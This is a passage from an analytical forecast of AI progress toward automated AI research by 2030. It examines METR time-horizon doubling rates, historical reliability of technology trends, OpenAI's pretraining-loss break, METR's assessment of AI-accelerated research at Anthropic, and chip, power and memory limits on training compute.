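| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 228, with old scores for models before 2023 | 196.5 days (6.5 months) |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 228 | 130.8 days (4.3 months) |
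| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 228 | 88.6 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | Up to late 2026 | New suite with much longer tasks | About 3.6 months |

In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

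Fitting only the models released since 2023 shortened METR's estimated doubling time for task length from about 196 days to 165 on the old tasks. Switching to the new tasks, with the same starting year, shortened it to 131. The new tasks shortened the doubling time because they lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent ones. One version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The new estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, so the old estimate of 165 is just outside it. But METR rescored only 14 of its 33 models, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

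Kinniment and colleagues published the next update on November 20, 2026, adding tasks that would take people far longer and some more open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

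The evidence supports a faster pace since about 2024 than before, but not a further speed-up during 2026. Although the successive doubling times of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months suggest steady acceleration, the January fit for models since 2024 gives 2.9 months, which is shorter than the November figure. Because the tasks changed, a small slowdown is as hard to rule out as a further speed-up.

The LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one expert's speed typically differs from another's, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting experts' failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised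 the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Measuring tasks by human time may also have exaggerated some of the growth. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AIs. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's January figures, the best models' horizons passed through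 that easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, so fits that start in 2023 or 2024 may overstate how quickly the models were improving. Horizons are now well past 30 minutes, where Fithian found METR's assumption close to correct.

### Working a projection

The projected wait for time horizons to reach a target length is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. Going from 16 hours, the most that METR's earlier suite could measure reliably, to a working month of about 167 hours takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or 3.4 doublings. That is about 22 months if each doubling takes 196.5 days, or 12 months if each takes 3.6 months.

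The most recent measured task length is about 40 hours, or one work week. A work month, about 167 hours, is log₂(167 ÷ 40) ≈ 2.1 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Time to one month, from 16 hours | Time to one month, from 40 hours | Horizon at the end of 2030, from 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 22 months | 13 months | 4 working years |
| 130.8 days | 15 months | 9 months | 57 working years |
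| 3.6 months | 12 months | 7 months | About 260 working years |

If the projection starts from the November update, models would reach a one-month horizon in early July 2027 at the fastest rate in the table and at the end of December 2027 at the slowest. Both dates could be somewhat earlier, because METR plots each model by its release date and GPT-6 Astra came out before the update.

An error in the starting value has a fairly small effect on the dates. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than 40 hours, every date would slip by 1.2 doublings, or about 4 months at the fast rate and 8 at the slow one. Requiring higher reliability causes a longer delay. On the illustrative curve above, the 80 percent horizon is 2.3 doublings behind the 50 percent horizon. At the fast rate, a model that could do month-long tasks 80 percent of the time would arrive in March 2028, about 8 months after one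 that could do them half the time.

The doubling time matters far more in the last column. After four years of growth, a doubling time of 196.5 days leads to projects that would take one person four years, while a doubling time of 3.6 months leads to projects that would take one person 260 years. No test could measure a horizon of 260 years, and whether the trend would continue for the full four years is a separate question.

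### The 16-hour ceiling

By the spring of 2026, METR's earlier suite had too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Locating the 50 percent point requires some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. If a model completes nearly everything, the curve crosses 50 percent somewhere beyond the data, and one or two results can move the crossing a long way. That is why the estimate Cotra reported in March had such a wide confidence interval.

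Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but they are expensive to time. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too. A "work week" task is therefore one that people think would take an expert a week. People often misjudge how long work will take, as Kahneman's curriculum team did. If they underestimate long tasks more than short ones, as seems plausible, METR's recent horizons are too low. Overestimates would make the horizons too high.

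### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are deliberately cleaner than most jobs. The AI and the human both start with no background, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who already knew the code might need much less time. Real work also involves other people and unwritten goals. In its original paper, METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. It later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of letting software score it.

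Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have led with its results on messy tasks. No model in the original data had a success rate above 30 percent on the messier half of the tasks. That figure is fair but dated, since the best of those models had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's paper also found that performance had improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves. If that still holds, accounting for messiness moves the forecast dates later but doesn't change the forecast rate of improvement.

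Better evidence now comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's coding agents do its researchers' work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed, without help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed about 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. Agents rarely did high-level planning.

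A model with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 90 percent of three-hour tasks, based on the illustrative curve. OpenAI's 46 percent implies a 50 percent horizon of about three hours, or slightly less, for its own work. Going from three hours to a one-month horizon takes 5.8 doublings, or 21 months at 3.6 months per doubling, compared with 7 months from METR's 40-hour value.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80 percent success. Faisal gives Naam's estimates for real work, after an adjustment, as about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. This claim is more serious, because a constant gap would only push the dates back,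 whereas a widening one would mean that METR's doubling time doesn't apply to real research.

The comparison is weaker than the size of the ratios suggests. Naam compares company data with values that forecasters inferred from another index, and these may be too high even if METR's own measurements are right. Some of the assigned tasks may have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses in an addendum. Help Net Security also reports that OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents longer and more complex tasks, so success rates can stay flat while ability rises. Still, Hong reported that no model met the standard for employees in an Epoch AI trial. Both this result and OpenAI's figures suggest that a METR horizon overstates how much of a real job a model can do alone.

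### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also included the judgment tasks on which models did poorly: designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

The usual explanation for AI's uneven progress across tasks is the way companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. This works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer in seconds. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so there is little to train on. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress, the three measures that had sped up were concentrated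 in programming and mathematics, which fits this explanation. Epoch AI cautioned that harder-to-check work might not have seen the same gain.

AI judgment is improving too. Moving from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year is a large improvement on an important task. But METR has only a few tasks that test judgment, and it scores them by human opinion. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Analysts have only a rough sense of the direction of progress in judgment, whereas they have a doubling time with a confidence interval for checkable work.

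### What task length leaves open about 2030

To answer the 2030 question with time horizons, an analyst needs to know what horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project concedes that no one knows this, even for coding alone. A hundred researchers working for a year put in about 200,000 hours, but that total isn't the horizon needed to match them, because METR counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be split up. METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a lab's work divides in a similar way, so the longest piece that can't easily be split up may be a few months or a few years.

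If a horizon of one or two working years is enough, the answer is probably yes, because every doubling time in the table reaches it before the end of 2030. But if AI is held back by a lack of judgment, which METR's checkable tasks don't test, even a horizon of 260 years would leave the question open. Two analysts can therefore accept the same curve and disagree completely about 2030.

Imperfect reliability causes a similar problem. If a project needs five month-long pieces of work and a model has a 50 percent chance of completing each, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or 3 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 33 percent. A company could let the model try each piece several times and keep the best result, but only if someone or something can recognize it. Retries also don't help with tasks that a model always fails, which for GPT-5 were about a third of those near its horizon.

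Even strong results in AI research can leave the question of judgment open. METR based its favorable view of Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly on information from Anthropic and a strong result on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model. The contest involves real AI research, but the winner is the entry that reaches a target score fastest.

Some forecasters have responded by projecting quantities more closely tied to AI's ability to do research. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and got a superhuman AI researcher by July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the model's settings. Extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave a date of mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has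 automated gave late 2027. All three dates fall well before the 2030 deadline. But research taste is much harder to measure than task length, and Lifland and colleagues warn that employees may overrate how much AI helps them.

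## How far a trend can be trusted

Any date projected from task length or research taste assumes that a measured trend will continue. To see how often trends do continue, researchers have compared past trends in older technologies with what happened next.

### What happened to older trends

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting the later years of a record from the earlier ones. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well. But the follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), shows that when one of these laws misses,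 the other usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount. Two fitted curves that give the same date in an AI forecast could therefore both be wrong.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how wrong simple extrapolation tends to be. They started with yearly costs for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, household appliances and solar panels, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From each past year in turn, they used the previous five annual changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. Several records contain sharp changes of trend that add to the measured errors, but Farmer and Lafond found these too small and too rare to make forecasting useless.

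Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Their results therefore apply to technologies that already have a trend, as AI does, and are of little use for judging new inventions in general. They also chose the 53 they kept by looking at each complete record, including the years they went on to forecast, so they could have excluded a technology whose progress stalled halfway. That probably makes trends look somewhat more dependable than they are.

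In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks add up, and the average is itself only an estimate, so the standard error of the forecast (the typical size of a miss) grows with distance. It is approximately:

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it is the larger term when the forecast extends more years ahead than the data cover. In practice, good and bad years tend to come in runs, and Farmer and Lafond found that this roughly doubles the squared error.

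Their example is solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The logarithm of the price had fallen by 0.10 a year, with K at 0.15 and 33 yearly changes on record. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15. The formula gives a standard error of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76, and the correction for runs raises it to 1.03. The 95 percent interval is $0.02 to $1.13, with about a 5 percent chance that the price does not fall. For 2017, four years ahead, the interval is $0.25 to $1.23, and the chance of no fall is about 17 percent, because the expected fall is smaller relative to the noise over a shorter period.

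The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in a four-year AI forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the typical yearly shock was about half a normal year's progress for transistors and a full year's progress for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology. If AI resembles transistors and an analyst has six years of data, the standard error is about 1.6 years of normal progress. The next four years would then have roughly a two-in-three chance of bringing between 2.4 and 5.6 years of normal progress. At METR's 6.5-month doubling time, even 2.4 years of progress would lengthen time horizons about twentyfold. If AI is as erratic as DNA sequencing, the standard error is 3.3 years of normal progress, and four years with hardly any progress are a real possibility.

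Farmer and Lafond's forecasts also became more accurate as they used more past data, at least up to 16 years. This is a reason to distrust a trend fitted only to the last year or two, unless there is good evidence that the rate has changed permanently.

### Sudden jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which a single event put a technology far ahead of its trend. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had risen by 2 units a year and then rose by 20 at once, the jump equaled ten years. By 2020 the group had found ten events that produced jumps of more than a century each. They included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons (measured by explosive power per kilogram), and the first intercontinental missile (measured by how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic).

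AI Impacts looked specifically for jumps, so its list can't show how often they occur. The list does show that an analyst who trusted every trend would have been right about most technologies but badly wrong about two of the most important weapons of the twentieth century.

### Different curves through the same points

Even without a jump, you often can't tell from a few years of data what kind of curve a trend follows. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double about once a year. The first is an S-curve that levels off at 200, the second keeps doubling every year, and in the third, each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the one before.

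| Year | S-curve | Steady doubling | Faster and faster doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 113 | 256 | About 1,000 |
| 12 | 191 | 4,096 | About 240,000 |

After four years the highest value is about a third above the lowest, a gap that ordinary measurement error in AI tests could easily hide. After eight years the highest is nine times the lowest. The third curve would reach infinity in year 20, so something would have to slow it before then.

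In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curve shapes by fitting each to older models and testing it on newer ones. On three of four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, two straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Its main test covered only six months ahead, which is too short to distinguish curves that mostly diverge later.

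Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed in February that METR's time horizons were growing exponentially. In November, METR estimated that they were doubling every 3.6 months, which makes it unlikely that growth had already begun to level off. The estimate can't rule out that growth will level off later, because a distant limit has little effect on the early part of an S-curve.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

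In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 and argued, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the record, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speed-up at four to ten times, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

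Because loss is measured on a logarithmic scale, a fall of 0.156 means that the model assigns about 17 percent more probability on average to the correct next fragment of text (e^0.156 = 1.17), while a fall of 0.022 means about 2 percent more. Loss fell as much in nine months at the new rate as in five years at the old one. By AI Impacts' standard, that is a modest break from the trend, and it came through faster improvement over several models rather than in one jump.

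The ratio is so large partly because the old slope was so flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being released almost three years apart. Models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and isn't measured by this loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. If the loss had been falling by 0.05 a year before 2026, the same recent progress would be a threefold acceleration.

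There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed how its models split text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so an uncorrected comparison could hide some of the earlier progress. A change made by 2024 can't explain a fall in 2026, however, so it casts more doubt on the size of the break than on whether there was one. The sample of unseen code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

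### Faster research or a backlog?

One explanation is that AI had begun to speed up OpenAI's research. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the compute and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown in 2026, so something must have improved unusually fast. But Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, which suggests most of the effect is still to come.

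In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong contributor gw prefers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas its human researchers had stored up, and then used computing power it already had for a few larger training runs. gw presents this as the explanation that others need to improve on, without claiming that it is definitely what happened.

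The two explanations imply different future slopes. Over the whole record, from 2022 to November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by a little under 0.05 a year on average. If a backlog of ideas caused the break, the slope should drift back toward that average as the backlog runs out. If AI is now doing much of the work, the slope should stay near 0.156 or get steeper. An analyst who extends the new slope to 2030 implicitly assumes the second explanation.

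Anthropic's data provide a partial check, since OpenAI's backlog could not have affected another company's models. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so the two curves can't be compared point by point. Still, the pattern suggests that a backlog explains much of OpenAI's sevenfold figure, while a smaller acceleration at both companies needs another cause.

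OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, yet two broad measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's index, show no break at that time. In a note on December 5, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning. Improvement in that skill can raise test scores even when the loss hardly changes. For example, if an index rose 15 points a year, better reasoning might have supplied 13 points and better pretraining 2 in 2025, then 5 and 10 in 2026. The contribution of pretraining would have grown fivefold with no break in the index.

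METR offers this only as a possible explanation, in a note, and its notes get less review than its reports. The explanation fits Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's ECI scores but barely changed the loss. The capability indexes are the better guide for the 2030 question because they more closely measure what a model can do.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

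The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

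METR estimates a twofold speedup on well-specified tasks relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, and considers 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of method, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR says this number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

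The estimated speed-up depends heavily on the date of the break when only a few models come after it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an article on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives the company's own earlier estimates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress sped up by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it sped up by a factor of 4.28, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. Another LessWrong contributor, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched the data quite well.

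A one-time jump fits the evidence less well than a lasting increase in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models could be read as a single step at Mythos, but Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading because they continue the faster climb.

The cause is harder to establish than the acceleration. METR's 80 percent for AI's share refers to the current speedup, and the group says other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the LessWrong contributor nostalgebraist questioned whether AI was the cause. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but the comment attributes that speedup to OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models had a speedup of similar size in late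 2025. Each company doubled its own pace once, so the frontier as a whole did not reach four times its old pace. Nobody credited AI research assistants with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's doubling may therefore also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which it adopted later.

If so, the gain might not repeat. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, another LessWrong discussion, makes this argument about the earlier speedup in METR's time horizons. Progress was unusually fast while companies were raising spending on reinforcement learning toward the level of pretraining. Once spending on the two was equal, the long-run trend could resume, with time horizons less than a year ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

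METR's reasons for crediting AI might answer this objection, but Anthropic redacted them, along with an analysis of possible bottlenecks, saying they contained confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can examine the acceleration in AECI, but they have to take the 80 percent largely on trust. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts in its favor.

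A lasting contribution from AI seems more likely than not, because METR saw the internal data and the unreleased models kept up the faster pace. But the 80 percent is a guess, and a forecast shouldn't depend on it. The evidence also arrived late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

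### When AI helps to build AI

Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If each had supplied half, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a standard economic formula makes algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of labor, so tripling that progress takes nine times the labor. Cotra estimates that researchers must have been sped up four to nine times, and perhaps ten now that they have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, although such reports may be too high.

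If the better models sped up research further, they would create a feedback loop. Davidson divides this loop into three stages: better models supply more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. The third stage could weaken if ideas get harder to find, and the second could weaken if experiments run short of computing power. Davidson thinks the twofold speedup shows that such a shortage doesn't block acceleration from the start. He adds that if AI didn't cause the speedup, progress must have become easier for some other reason, which would strengthen the third stage.

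Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how long each round of improvement takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first round takes 12 months. If each round takes 20 percent less time than the last, about seven rounds fit in four years. If all rounds take the same time, four fit, and if each takes 20 percent longer, about three do. Forecasters who extend a curve fitted to past progress assume that the rounds stay about equal, so they would predict automated research too late in the first case and too early in the last. After only one or two rounds, they could hardly tell from the data which case they were in.

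The loop would also change the historical base rate. The earlier calculation based on total researcher-years gave about a 2 percent chance of success by the end of 2030, assuming the total grows by about half in four years. If AI multiplied the whole field's research labor by ten for those four years, the total would grow about sixfold. The period would then count as 43 ordinary years of research instead of 10, and the chance would rise to 43 ÷ (299 + 174 + 43), or about 8 percent. This assumption is generous, because it applies to the entire field a gain reported by one company's staff. The estimate is still low because it depends mostly on the starting guess of 1 in 300.

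Most technologies in the historical record could not help develop themselves, which makes them a weaker reference class for AI. Computers are a partial exception, since engineers have used them for decades to design better chips. This did not lead to explosive progress; in Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor costs fell by about 40 percent a year for nearly four decades, with plenty of noise. But people still had to come up with the ideas and decide which designs to pursue, and automated AI research would take over those tasks.

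## Checking the projection against chips, power and money

Larger training runs need more chips, electricity and money, whether people or AI systems do the research. An analyst can therefore test a compute trend by projecting the compute to a given date, converting it into chips, power and cost, and comparing each with what could be available by then. Whichever runs out first limits the compute. Some shortages only raise the price, and a company that can pay still gets what it needs. Others can't be fixed with money, at least for a few years. For example, paying more won't get a power line that takes ten years to build finished in four.

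### A worked conversion

Suppose the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations in July 2025. It would reach 5 × 10²⁶ × 5³, or 6.3 × 10²⁸, in mid-2028 and 5 × 10²⁶ × 5⁵, or 1.6 × 10³⁰, in mid-2030. The conversions are:

- Operations to chips. The usual unit is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second when it works with short, 8-bit numbers. If a run lasts 180 days and puts 40 percent of that capacity to use, each H100 contributes 1.24 × 10²² operations.
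- Chips to power. Amazon's New Carlisle data center, which Anthropic uses, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and 1.1 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity, according to Epoch AI. That is 1.57 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, found that chips' energy efficiency had improved by 28 percent a year, so the power figures below are divided by 1.28 for each year after 2026.
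- Chips to money. New Carlisle cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the historical gain in computing per dollar is about 30 percent a year, so the cost is divided by 1.3 each year.

The same newsletter estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them that year. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The last row of the table assumes this growth continues.

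| | Mid-2028, fivefold growth | Mid-2030, fourfold growth | Mid-2030, fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 5.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |
| H100-equivalents | 5 million | 41 million | 126 million |
| Power | 4.8 GW | 24 GW | 74 GW |
| Capital cost | $150 billion | $720 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| Share of all AI chips sold by the previous December | 4% | 5% | 15% |

The 2028 training run looks feasible. Epoch AI expects the largest single site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. The run needs more chips than that, but a company could link two sites, or train at one for eight months instead of six.

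The training run that fivefold annual growth implies for 2030 does not look feasible, and power is the first obstacle. That run would need 74 GW. According to S&P Global, the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI projected in August 2025 that all AI in the United States could need more than 50 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the most power one company could assemble for a single run by 2030 was 2 to 45 GW, with a best guess of 8 GW. The fivefold trend would pass 8 GW in late 2028 and 45 GW in early 2030. A company limited to 8 GW in mid-2030 could run a training job only about 340 times as large as Grok 4's, which is average growth of 3.2-fold a year. With 45 GW, the average could be 4.5-fold.

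Several of the inputs could be off by a factor of two without changing these dates much, because when compute grows fivefold a year, an error of that size shifts them by only about five months. For example, OpenAI's data centers used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, which would cut the 74 GW to 52 GW.

### Chips and memory

Packaging was the bottleneck in making AI chips in 2023 and 2024. In this step TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, joins the processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Factory space for the processors themselves was plentiful. Epoch AI estimated that the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use about 5 percent of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip. Production of AI chips could therefore grow much faster than total factory capacity, by displacing other products.

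A check that ignores this can set the ceiling far too low. The consultancy London Economics assumed that AI chip manufacturing could grow by at most 10.7 percent a year, enough for 63 GW of new data centers worldwide through 2030. But if the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 28 percent, the electricity those chips need nearly doubles every year. American grid operators were expecting 57 GW in the United States alone. On London Economics' assumption, that would take more than 90 percent of the world's new chips, while the country buys slightly less than half, CIO Dive reports. Comparing a power forecast with chip supply is still a good idea, and the grid operators may well have been counting projects that will never open.

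That growth is already slower than in 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page also reports that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. If new supply grew only 1.5-fold a year after 2026, the world would have about 290 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The fivefold run would then need 43 percent of them, more than Epoch AI thought any one company was likely to own.

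Memory is the most visible shortage of 2026. According to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), the market researcher IDC found that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29 percent in 2026 and shipments to fall about 14 percent. So far, AI companies have been able to get more memory by outbidding phone makers. If AI already takes half, taking all the rest would double its supply, enough for about nine months of growth at the recent rate. After that, further growth would depend on new memory plants or chips that need less memory.

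Even so, the memory already on order could run many AI researchers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* page cites an estimate that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. A company that replaced its research staff with 100,000 AI agents would need at most 0.3 percent of that memory. A memory shortage matters to the 2030 question mainly if it delays the training of a model good enough to do the work, or leaves too little memory for that model's experiments.

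### Electricity

Power is the limit most likely to become a hard ceiling because plants and transmission lines take so long to build. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) gives about four years for a large gas plant, from planning to completion, more than ten for an average overhead transmission line, and nearly twenty for the most recent American nuclear expansion. If a utility starts planning in December 2026, a gas plant would open around the end of 2030 and a transmission line at least six years later. Some of the delay comes from paperwork and queues. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that gas and solar plants could be built in under two years once construction began, but that new plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

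Within those limits, companies can get more power by spending more. Epoch AI calculated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power AI chips would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford to generate its own electricity. Utilities can also run their existing plants more. In modeling by Rhodium Group, a research firm, existing gas and coal plants supply 55 to 85 percent of the extra demand if data centers need more power than expected before 2030, because developers can't add much new capacity in time. Customers pay more, but the data centers get their power until those plants reach capacity.

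RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that a package of reforms could unlock 92 to 297 GW of power in the United States by 2030. The largest share, 65 to 130 GW, would come from faster grid connections and from letting new generators use spare connection rights at existing plants. The top of RAND's range assumes that agencies and utilities act quickly and together. Politics could also slow data center construction. At least nine states have considered repealing tax breaks for data centers, and New York has considered a one-year halt to building large ones.

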